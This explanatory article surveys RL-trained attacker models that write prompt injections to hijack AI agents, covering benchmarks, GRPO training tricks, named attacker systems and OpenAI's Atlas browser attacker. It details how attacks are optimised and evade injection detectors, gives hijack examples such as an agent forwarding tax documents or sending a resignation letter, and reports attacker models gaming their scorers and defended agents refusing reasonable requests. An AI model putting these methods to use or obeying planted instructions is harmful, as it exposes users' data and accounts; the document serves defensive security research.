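# Long-horizon hijacking of AI agents by attacker models trained with reinforcement learning

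## AI agents, planted instructions and learning from reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a file store and reading what they return. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can plant text that tries to give the agent orders. Security researchers call this text a prompt injection, and they call it hijacking when the agent goes on to act for whoever planted it. The first injections were mostly fixed templates that people wrote by hand. Since 2025, companies and universities have trained language models to write injections, rewarding them each time one succeeds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, describes one such attacker model and reports that its hijacks run for tens or even hundreds of steps.

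Researchers disagree about the best defence. Some would train the agent on these attacks until it resists them. Others assume some attacks will always get through, and would use ordinary software to restrict what a hijacked agent can reach or do. Much of the dispute depends on measurements, which rely on a few terms that different papers use in different senses.

### The agent loop

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of labelled agent runs, represents the agent loop as a sequence. The agent starts from a user's instruction. At each step it produces a thought, picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments and receives an observation, which is the tool's output. The next action depends on everything accumulated so far, including the latest observation. The agent needs this information to do its task. To pay a bill, for example, it must first read the amount. But the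 observation is text that the agent did not write and the user may never have seen.

Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. A conventional program can keep its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives the user's request, an email and a web page all as text. Its training has also given it a strong tendency to follow instructions in text.

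In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to go through the unread email and summarise the key points. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns a batch of messages. In one of them, an attacker tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent ignores the instruction, the user gets a summary that may mention an odd email. If the agent follows it, it searches for the documents, attaches them and sends them. The agent might legitimately take each of these actions for another task, and the attacker has exploited no flaw in the mail software.

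A hijacked run begins with some ordinary steps, followed by the observation that carries the injection and then steps that serve the attacker. Pinjari and Saint-Germain distinguish three variants. In a full hijack, the agent never returns to the user's task. In a partial hijack, it spends a step or two on the attacker's goal and then resumes, so the user in the inbox case would still receive a summary. In a delayed hijack, it reads the injection, carries on normally, and acts on it later. A simple classifier using only surface features caught 88.0% of the full hijacks, 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of the partial ones. The runs are synthetic, so the figures don't measure how common each variant is in practice, but they suggest that the hijacks a user is least likely to notice are also hard for simple software to catch.

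### Whose instructions count

The inbox case is an *indirect* injection, because the text arrives in third-party content and the user is the victim. In a *direct* injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's rules. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, regard indirect injection as the broader and more severe threat. Planted content can reach other people's agents, whereas malicious users can hijack only their own.

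Developers have responded with an order of authority called the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) sets out OpenAI's current version, which ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and tool outputs last. OpenAI calls this arrangement the Chain of Command in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. The other large providers label their messages differently, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto one common order, in which system-level messages rank above user messages and user messages rank above tool results. A tool result keeps its low rank even when the interface delivers it inside a user message.

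Guo and colleagues give a formal rule for resolving conflicts between instructions. It starts with the set B₀ of all possible responses and works from the highest rank to the lowest. The instructions at rank i allow a set of responses Cᵢ. If Cᵢ overlaps with Bᵢ₋₁, the set left by the higher ranks, the model keeps only the overlap, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If the two do not overlap, the model ignores the lower-ranking instruction and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

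Taken literally, this rule does not exclude the planted instruction in the inbox case, because an agent can both summarise the email and forward the tax documents. A further rule does exclude it. By default, a model must treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information and not as something to obey, according to OpenAI's document, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Developers try to train models to follow both rules, but nothing in the surrounding software enforces them, and Guo and colleagues describe robust compliance as difficult to train.

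### Two test suites

AgentDojo is one of two collections of test cases that recur in the research. It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and online banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. This gives 629 cases, with 240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking. After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated accounts to check, for example, whether the agent transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

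The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves its goal. AgentDojo also reports two measures of usefulness, which are how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack and how many it completes correctly under attack. The suite has grown since 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings, so AgentDojo figures from different papers do not always refer to the same cases.

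Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a second test suite in *AgentDyn* because they thought AgentDojo made certain defences look better than they are. AgentDojo's tasks take 3.49 steps on average, and in 91 of the 97 the agent can plan the whole sequence before reading anything. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan will therefore look both safe and useful there. AgentDyn combines 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, and all of them require the agent to revise its plan along the way. Each also contains at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a prompt to log in before checkout, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions cannot finish. The planted text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, which on a web page means the advertising banner rather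 than the owner's own text.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

The phrase "long-horizon attack" covers at least three different things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In some attacks, the attacker plants instructions once, and the agent needs many steps to carry them out. OpenAI describes attacks of this kind that take tens or hundreds of steps. AgentDojo measures a shorter version, with attacker goals of one to twenty steps. In AgentDyn, the user's task is long instead, and Li and colleagues deliberately kept the planted instructions simple so that any agent could carry them out. A high ASR on AgentDyn therefore shows that an attacker can divert an agent in the middle of a complicated job, but not how long the attacker could keep control afterwards.

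In other work, the attacker intervenes repeatedly. AgentLAB includes two such indirect attacks. In objective drifting, slanted content in product descriptions and search results accumulates over up to 15 turns, until a shopping agent told to favour low prices favours a brand instead. In task injection, up to five coordinated texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps. Jiang and colleagues compared task injection with a single fixed injection. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o, while neither attack succeeded against Claude 4.5. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of repetition, because the repeated attack could also adapt its wording to the agent's behaviour and the fixed one could not. When they varied the two factors separately, extra turns raised the success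 rate more steeply than extra rounds of rewording.

The third meaning concerns memory. Many agents save notes in one session and retrieve them in the next, and those notes can include a planted instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) observes that AgentDojo cannot detect this, because it measures effects only in the session where the agent encounters the injection. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, built a test that can. They add planted text to one tool result, let ordinary tasks continue without further interference, and count only what happens after the first session. Their main measure, behavioural reach, is the share of runs in which the agent pursues the attacker's goal in at least one of those later sessions.

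The two measures can differ widely. When an automated process had refined the injections for the memory system Graphiti, the ASR in the first session was 4.3%, but behavioural reach was 30.1%. A single-session test would have made that agent look nearly safe. Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held around fifty sessions of harmless conversation. The planted instruction then surfaced less often, but it still influenced later behaviour in four of the five memory systems.

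### Reward and success rates

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Guo and colleagues contrast this with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed examples. For an attacker model, each attempt is an injection, and the score can be as simple as one if the target did what the attacker wanted and zero if it did not, so nobody needs to supply examples of good injections. OpenAI gives another reason for choosing RL, which is that it works even when success is rare and visible only at the end, as in a long attack.

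*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the training objective as J = E[r(z, p)], where z is a test case, p is an injection that the attacker model writes for it, and r is the grade of one or zero. J is thus the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the training cases, so the attacker model trains directly on the quantity that researchers later report.

For the reported results, they sample ten injections per test case. ASR@1 is the share of injections that succeed, and ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one of the ten succeeds. On AgentDyn, their best attacker scored an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. If every case were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, an ASR@1 of 18.3% would imply an ASR@10 of about 87%. The actual figure is roughly half that because the successes are concentrated in the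 more vulnerable cases, while in more than half of the cases all ten attempts failed. ASR@1 is the better guide when an attacker gets one chance, and ASR@10 is better when the attacker can keep sending emails and failed attempts raise no alarm.

An ASR also depends on both the attacker and the target. Against GPT-5.6-Terra on AgentDojo, a fixed injection template never succeeded, while the attacker of Yin and colleagues reached an ASR@10 of 29.9%. Counting attempts leaves out the computation used to train an attacker beforehand. *AutoPI* (2026) compares attackers on AgentDojo with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Two attackers trained in advance succeeded on their first attempt in 42.6% and 31.9% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for the starting text of an untrained attacker. The main comparison in *AutoPI* therefore gives every attacker the same total computing budget, including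 training.

### What the attacker can see

Most academic work assumes *black-box* access. The attacker can send the target inputs and watch what it does, but cannot see its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An outsider with an account on a commercial service has roughly this access. *Climbing the Hill* uses this setting, as does *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier method from an overlapping team.

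A stronger attacker can also read the target's reasoning, the working text that a model produces before it acts. Jiang and colleagues call this "white-box" access, though elsewhere the term usually means access to the weights. OpenAI's attacker model has this access, but the company does not show the reasoning to outsiders. The access could be a considerable advantage, because a black-box attacker learns little from a failed attempt except that it failed, whereas the reasoning may show what made the target detect the injection.

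Even in the black-box setting, the attacker model in *Climbing the Hill* receives the user's request before it writes the injection. Someone who plants an email in practice will seldom know what its recipient will later ask an agent to do. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that extra knowledge about the system or the victim helped attacks only marginally. However, their attacks were generic templates, and an attacker model that has learned to build its text around the user's request may depend much more on knowing that request.

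## How an attacker model learns to write hijacking text

An attacker model begins as an ordinary language model, often a small one. The three best-documented attackers, RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject, started from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and learned to hijack commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three improved by repeating the same basic loop.

In the inbox case, the attacker model receives the user's request (summarise the unread email) and a goal (send the tax documents to an outside address). It writes a batch of candidate injections. Software puts each one into an email and runs the target agent on the user's request. A checker scores each injection one if the right documents went to the right address and zero otherwise, and an update then adjusts the attacker model's weights. The process repeats with another request and goal.

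### From scores to updates

Training adjusts the attacker model's weights, φ, to push up J, the average success rate of a single injection:

J(φ) = E_z E_{p ~ π_φ(·|z)} [ r(z, p) ]

where π_φ(p|z) is the probability that a model with those weights writes the injection p for the test case z. With access to the target's weights, an attacker could calculate which changes of wording would raise J. A black-box attacker sees only the scores, which is why Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, chose RL for their attacker, RL-Hammer.

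RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject all build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. Some older RL methods train a second model to predict how well each attempt should do. GRPO instead samples several attempts at the same test case and compares them with one another. Each attempt i gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's mean score and σ is the group's standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.

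Suppose the attacker model writes eight injections and one succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The successful injection has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125/0.33, about −0.38. The update makes the successful text more probable and the other seven less probable, in proportion to these advantages. The update also limits how far the probability of any text can usefully move in one round, so that one lucky success does not change the model too much.

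A success gets a larger advantage when fewer injections in the group succeed. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1, but if seven succeed, each success gets only +0.38. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed, though by then the model has little left to learn about that case.

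### Why successes are scarce

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues work out how often a group teaches the attacker anything. If a single injection succeeds with probability s, a group of K injections contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

A group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of producing an update when the attacker model's success rate per attempt is 10%, about 8% when the rate is 1%, and under 1% when it is 0.1%. Against a strong target, nearly all of an untrained attacker model's attempts can therefore fall in groups that produce no update.

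Attacks that need several actions make this worse. If the agent takes each required action with a probability of one half, independently of the others, an attack with one action succeeds half the time, and almost every group of eight is informative. With five actions, the success rate is about 3%, and 22% of groups are informative. With ten, the success rate is 0.1%, and fewer than 1% of groups are informative. Real actions are not independent, since an agent that has followed one planted instruction may be more likely to follow the next, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

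A score of one or zero also hides partial progress. In the inbox case, an injection that gets the agent to find and attach the documents, but not to send them, scores the same as one the agent ignores. According to *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which introduced AutoInject, attacks that only try to make a chatbot comply with a forbidden request are easier to optimise. An attacker who can see the chatbot's word probabilities can track how likely the chatbot is to start an agreeable answer. But a hijack needs a particular tool call with the correct details, and a target that is more compliant in general may still make the wrong call.

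Published results fit this account. InjecAgent, a test suite that several of these papers use, tests a single decision. The agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo gives the agent every tool in the environment and runs whole tasks. PISmith's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano was 95% on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. The suites differ in more than the number of actions, so task length alone may not explain the gap.

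Some attacks fail for reasons other than the target's resistance to hijacking. When Wen and colleagues gave the targets the attacker's goals in AgentDojo as if the user had asked for them, GPT-4o completed only 63% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. The maximum attack success rate against GPT-4o is therefore about 63%, which makes a result of 51% stronger than it looks. Most evaluations don't report this maximum, as *AutoPI* points out, and readers then assume that it is 100%.

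Scarce reward can also make an attacker look harmless until well into its training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained attackers with GRPO against several published defences. Against one of these, DataSentinel, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first, so stopping the run early would have made the defence look effective. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. Scores rose more smoothly against other defences.

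### Training on an easy and a hard target together

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues released in October 2025, was an early attempt to solve the problem. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker with plain GRPO. The attacker reached an attack success rate of about 60% against an undefended copy of the same model, but its rate stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences. Training on the easy target first and then switching to a harder one did not help, because the attacker had already specialised in tricks that worked only on the easy target.

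Partway through training on an easy target, however, the attacker occasionally found something that also worked on a hard one, so RL-Hammer trains against both at once. An injection earns full reward if it hijacks both targets and part of the reward if it hijacks only one. Suppose that one injection in a group of eight hijacks the easy target and none hijacks the hard one. If the attacker were training on the hard target alone, every advantage would be zero. With both targets, the successful injection scores higher than the rest. Its advantage is again +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a half reward and a full one. The attacker therefore keeps learning, and some of what it learns may eventually work on the hard target too.

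Wen and colleagues also removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, since an attacker model doesn't need to stay good at anything else. They gave no reward to injections that broke a simple format rule, because without the rule the attacker drifted into writing extremely long, repetitive text.

On 100 held-out InjecAgent cases, the attackers reached an attack success rate of 98% against GPT-4o, 92% against both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5. The paper's text gives 80% or more for every target, but its own results for the last two are lower. Each attacker was trained against the model it was tested on, and the GPT-5 attacker was also trained against GPT-5-mini. Fixed templates scored at most 5% against any of these models. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer reached 51% against GPT-4o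 and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the better of two templates.

The joint reward stops giving the attacker a training signal once all eight injections hijack the easy target and none hijacks the hard one, because all eight then earn the same partial reward and every advantage is zero again. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports a training run that ended in roughly this state. The attacker's success rate was 98.4% on the easy target, the open model GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, and 3.2% on a target with the paper's own defence. The defence may be strong, but this result cannot show whether a better-trained attacker would have got through.

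### Keeping attempts varied and weighting rare successes

In PISmith (March 2026), Yin and colleagues studied how plain GRPO fails when successes are rare, rather than using an easy target. They found two separate problems.

The first is a loss of variety. When only a few injections have ever worked, GRPO keeps reinforcing the exact patterns they contain. The attacker model's outputs grow more alike, so it is less likely to find anything new, and eventually it repeats one narrow kind of text that seldom works. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations and low when it nearly always picks the same one. PISmith adds a reward for entropy that grows as the success rate falls. The reward applies only when entropy has fallen below a set level, because a permanent reward pushed the attacker model towards random, incoherent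 text.

The second problem is that successes have too little influence on training when they are rare. In the group with one success, the seven failures together weigh as much as the success (7 × 0.38 is about 2.65). The success is more informative, though, because it reveals a weakness in the target, while a failure shows only that one wording did not work. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of successful injections by a factor that grows as successes become rarer. With an illustrative factor of three, the success would count for about +7.9 while each failure stayed at −0.38. As the attacker improves, the factor falls to one, which restores ordinary GRPO.

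Yin and colleagues tested each change against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned to resist injections. Plain GRPO had an average ASR@1 of 5% across 13 collections of question-answering and document tasks. Weighting successes without the entropy bonus raised it only to 9%, because there were hardly any successes to weight. The entropy bonus alone raised it to 57%, and both changes together raised it to 87%. RL-Hammer, with the same starting model and training data, reached 48%. None of these tasks involves an agent using tools, so the results show how well the training method works but provide little evidence about hijacking.

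The AgentDojo results are more relevant to agents. PISmith's ASR@10 and ASR@1 were 78% and 62% against GPT-4o-mini, 81% and 64% against GPT-4.1-nano, and 38% and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The attacker had trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks and was tested on the whole suite, so some of the test cases came from a domain it had trained on. When Yin and colleagues added GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to the training, the figures for GPT-5-nano rose to 75% and 52%, which means the earlier result reflected the attacker's narrow training at least as much as the target's resistance.

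Neither the entropy bonus nor the extra weight can help if no attempt ever succeeds. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and both methods scored 0% on AgentDyn. Yin and colleagues overcame this cold start by training against progressively harder targets.

### Ranking the failures

AutoInject, which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, can learn from groups in which every injection fails. It stores the best injection found so far, and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimates the probability that each new candidate is more likely to succeed than the stored one. This estimate is part of the reward, so two failed injections can receive different scores.

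The full reward is

R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

where r_sec records whether the attacker achieved its goal, r_util whether the agent also completed the user's task, and r_pref is the judge's estimate. The three weights set how much each part counts, and the weight on the judge's estimate changes as training progresses, so that real successes can take over once they appear.

Suppose that in a group of eight failed injections, the judge gives one a score of 0.7 and the rest 0.3, and nothing else differs. The advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, so the judge's scores change the attacker model as strongly as a real hijack would. The method can therefore make progress without any successes, but if the judge were wrong about the target, its scores would push training in the wrong direction just as strongly.

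Chen and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test how much the judge and the updates to the attacker model each contributed. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.6%. The ASR fell to 25.0% without the judge, 19.4% without updates to the attacker model, and 17.4% without either. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the full method reached 97.7%, but sampling from the untrained attacker model and keeping the best result already reached 90.5%. Training made a bigger difference against GPT-5-nano, where attacks succeeded much less often without it.

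Rewarding the attacker model when the agent also completes the user's task makes a hijack harder to notice, because the user still gets the summary they asked for. Chen and colleagues treat this part of the reward as optional, because an outsider will rarely know whether someone else's agent completed its task. The extra reward suits a developer testing its own product, or an attacker practising on a private copy of the system.

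On the full AgentDojo suite, AutoInject's attack success rate was 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash (compared with 23.6% for the best template), 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano (20.5%) and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano (1.6%). On the banking tasks alone, AutoInject reached 12.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues accessed through a service that adds its own filter. On a selection of AgentDojo's hardest tasks, it reached 21.9% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while no template exceeded 3.1%.

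These figures are not comparable with an ASR@1, because AutoInject trains separately on each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal and can make up to 260 attempts at each. GPT-5-nano completed more user tasks under attack (90.2%) than without an attack (80.4%), which Chen and colleagues attribute to the reward for completing the user's task. The repeated attempts may also help to explain the gain. AutoInject stops early on a case only when the agent has achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's, so it has many chances to find a run in which the agent happens to do well. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell under attack, from 48.5% to 41.8%.

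### How attackers cheat the scoring

RL increases whatever the checker measures, whether or not it corresponds to a real hijack. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. They scored attacks by how probable a certain phrase became in the target's output. The attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but showed almost nothing about whether StruQ could stop an injection.

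Another way to cheat is to change something that no real attacker could reach. Someone who controls part of a web page can alter its text, but not the format or workings of the agent's search tool. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defenders at once. Each attack is confined to a designated place, such as one tool result or a few unprotected files. Language models and ordinary code then check whether the attack is valid, and an invalid attack gets zero reward even if it works.

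Ambiguous tasks are harder to check, because the attack can be valid. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a system message forbade Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checker counted the Chinese characters as a breach, although the rule's author probably didn't mean to ban a language. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common tricks among their attacker models. An attacker that specialises in them will have a high attack success rate without finding any security flaw. If developers then train an agent on its attacks, the agent may learn to refuse reasonable requests.

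When Wen and colleagues offered a separate bonus for obeying the format rule, the attacker concentrated on the format and neglected the attack, even when the bonus was small. They got better results by rewarding an injection only if it both followed the format rule and succeeded as an attack. Similarly, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains attackers to extract forbidden answers from chatbots, multiplies the attacker's score by a factor for how faithful its prompt is to the assigned goal. A fluent prompt that pursues an easier goal therefore receives almost no reward.

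Variety is especially difficult to reward. A trained RL-Hammer attacker tends to settle on one pattern and use it for every goal. Wen and colleagues added rewards based on several measures of textual difference, but the attacker raised its scores mostly through superficial changes. With a measure based on shared words, it varied capital letters and swapped individual words. With a measure based on meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. A reward for evading a language model that screened for injections worked better, cutting detection from 85% to zero while the attack success rate on the target remained at 97%. That reward directly measured what the researchers wanted, which was evasion of the detector, while the variety rewards measured differences in wording or topic, which can occur without a new strategy.

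Nasr and colleagues inspected all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring. Manual checks were needed even with AgentDojo, which scores attacks with fixed code. In a competition they ran on AgentDojo tasks, the automatic evaluation sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Searching for each attack afresh

An attacker can also adapt without training. Search methods look for a text that works in one particular case, and leave the weights of the model that writes the injections unchanged. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, a program keeps a pool of candidate injections. It gives a language model a sample of them, along with their results, and prompts it to write improved versions. The program then tries these on the target, adds the most promising to the pool and repeats the process.

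On a selection of AgentDojo cases, with a limit of 800 queries per case, this search succeeded in 100% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. A standard template had succeeded in 30% and 0%, respectively. The median successful search took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. Scarce reward is also a problem for search, because, as Nasr and colleagues note, search is little better than random guessing when the only feedback is a one or a zero. They therefore had a second language model grade each failure from 1 to 10, which serves much the same purpose as AutoInject's judge.

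Training produces a model that can write an injection for a new case immediately, whereas a search produces one text for one case and must start over for the next. PISmith trained on 100 examples from a single collection of questions and then succeeded on 12 other collections. Yin and colleagues report that it also needed fewer total queries against Meta-SecAlign-8B than the search methods they tested, whose average ASR@1 was between 11% and 21%.

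In practice the two approaches overlap. AutoInject updates a model's weights but starts over for every pairing, so it resembles a search that uses RL. Some of RL-Hammer's attackers learned to put the same sentences before and after any goal, and Wen and colleagues observe that one could then discard the attacker model and use those sentences as a template.

Direct comparisons do not consistently favour training an attacker model over other methods. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with their own reconstruction of the search by Nasr and colleagues, whose code was not public. Against small open models, AutoInject scored 42.5% and the search 40.0% on Qwen3-4B, and both scored 35.0% on Gemma3-4B. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject led by 36.6% to 13.9%. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks without training an attacker model, compared its attack with RL-Hammer and PISmith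 on GPT-4o-mini behind a range of defences. Both improved when they received the full amount of training that their own papers specify, but AutoDojo's attack was still the strongest against eight of the defences.

Each of these papers tests its own method against rivals, and the result can depend on how the paper accounts for training. In *AutoPI*, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* still came first when training counted toward the budget, at 84.1% against Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI's own untrained attacker was second, ahead of another trained attacker at 57.3%. Against Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, AutoPI's attacker succeeded in more scenarios than any other. Counting all of the training against one set of tests is fair for someone who wants to break into a single system. But it understates the value of a trained attacker to a developer who needs a large and constantly changing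 supply of attacks, because once the attacker is trained, each additional injection takes little more than generating the text.

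## The case for training agents against trained attackers

A developer who has a trained attacker can use its injections for adversarial training, in which the agent is rewarded for ignoring attacks and finishing the user's task. Developers already did this with attacks from human testers, prompted language models and real incidents. According to Wallace and colleagues, these collections are too small, so a model soon learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to new kinds of attack. A trained attacker can keep producing new attacks and improve as the agent does.

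Outsiders can train attackers too, so the developer has to find the attacks first. OpenAI argued in December 2025 that it has three advantages over outside attackers: large-scale computing power, knowledge of its own defences, and access to its models' full reasoning.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that target people online and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. This requires finding attacks early and training the agent on them so that it also resists attacks nobody has found yet. Computing power and inside knowledge help OpenAI find attacks, but they cannot guarantee that the agent will resist new ones.

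### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser for Macs, on 21 October 2025. Its agent mode could click and type on web pages for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use saved passwords. It could still read a mailbox and send messages from it, which is all the attacker needs in the inbox case.

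On 22 December, OpenAI described an attacker model that it had trained against this agent with RL. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise its draft and runs the simulation again, often several times, before it submits a final version. In the inbox case, the record might show that the agent found the tax documents but hesitated over the unfamiliar address. An attacker such as PISmith would receive only a score of zero for that attempt.

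OpenAI gives three reasons for training its attacker with RL. First, RL suits goals such as a bank transfer, which take many steps and show success only at the end. Second, it lets OpenAI start from its most capable models, so the attacker gets better at planning whenever they do. Third, RL resembles the way a persistent human attacker tries different approaches and repeats what succeeds, and it can use large amounts of computing power to do this.

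The first reason needs qualification, because long tasks also produce more groups of attempts that all fail, and RL learns nothing from those groups. The simulator probably helps, because an attacker that can repair a draft several times will succeed more often. OpenAI published no comparison of the Atlas attacker with and without the simulator.

OpenAI says most earlier automated testing found simple failures, such as a model printing a chosen phrase or making one unintended tool call. It says its own attacker can pursue goals that take the agent tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

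OpenAI demonstrated one attack, in which the attacker places an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as authoritative and resigns on the user's behalf. It never writes the out-of-office reply, so this is a full hijack and the user might notice it. OpenAI did not state how many steps the hijack took, or how often attacks of any length succeeded.

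In response to the attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent's model against them, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI describes this as part of a continuing cycle. Training focuses on the attacks that currently succeed, while engineers study the recorded runs for ways to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other protections outside the model. OpenAI can also add new techniques it sees criminals using to the cycle.

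OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The company is the main advocate of adversarial training, but it still treated the method as one layer of protection among several. It kept advising users to leave the agent logged out where possible, to check each confirmation request carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email requires.

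In February 2026, OpenAI made the agent in its Atlas browser more persistent in tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, which also gave it more chances to read one planted by an attacker. In July, the company announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a reshuffle, with the agent's browsing abilities moving to a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads, where available, among the replacement's features, so the newer agent may be able to do somewhat more than the one in the December demonstration.

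### Training both sides at once

In the Atlas cycle, OpenAI retrained the agent after the attacker had found a weakness. Self-play trains the attacker and the defender at the same time, so each has to keep adjusting to the other. Liu and colleagues tried this with chatbots in Self-RedTeam, published in June 2025. Natasha Jaques, a co-author of the method, reports in the 2025 talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that self-play cut harmful outputs by 95% while refusals rose by 5%.

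Jaques also offers a theoretical argument for self-play, based on the Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and that a safe reply to every prompt exists. Then no prompt produces a harmful answer at equilibrium. The defender could always give the safe reply, which would leave the attacker nothing to win, so the attacker wins nothing at equilibrium. If some prompt could still produce a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out.

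The guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, the attacker can write any prompt that a real adversary might, and the scoring recognises every harmful answer. Training two large models against each other does not ensure any of these conditions. The argument also applies less neatly to agents, which must finish a task as well as resist an attack.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training to agents with a method called ARLAS. The agent works on small web tasks and holds invented private details, such as a password. The attacker adds text to the page before each of the agent's actions, so here the attacker's interventions extend over time. If the agent leaks a private detail, the attacker scores +1 and the agent −1. If the agent finishes its task, the scores reverse. If the task fails or runs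 out of steps, both score −1. Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, but the shared penalty means it is not quite one. The penalty is useful because it prevents the agent from scoring well by refusing to act and the attacker from scoring well by merely obstructing the task.

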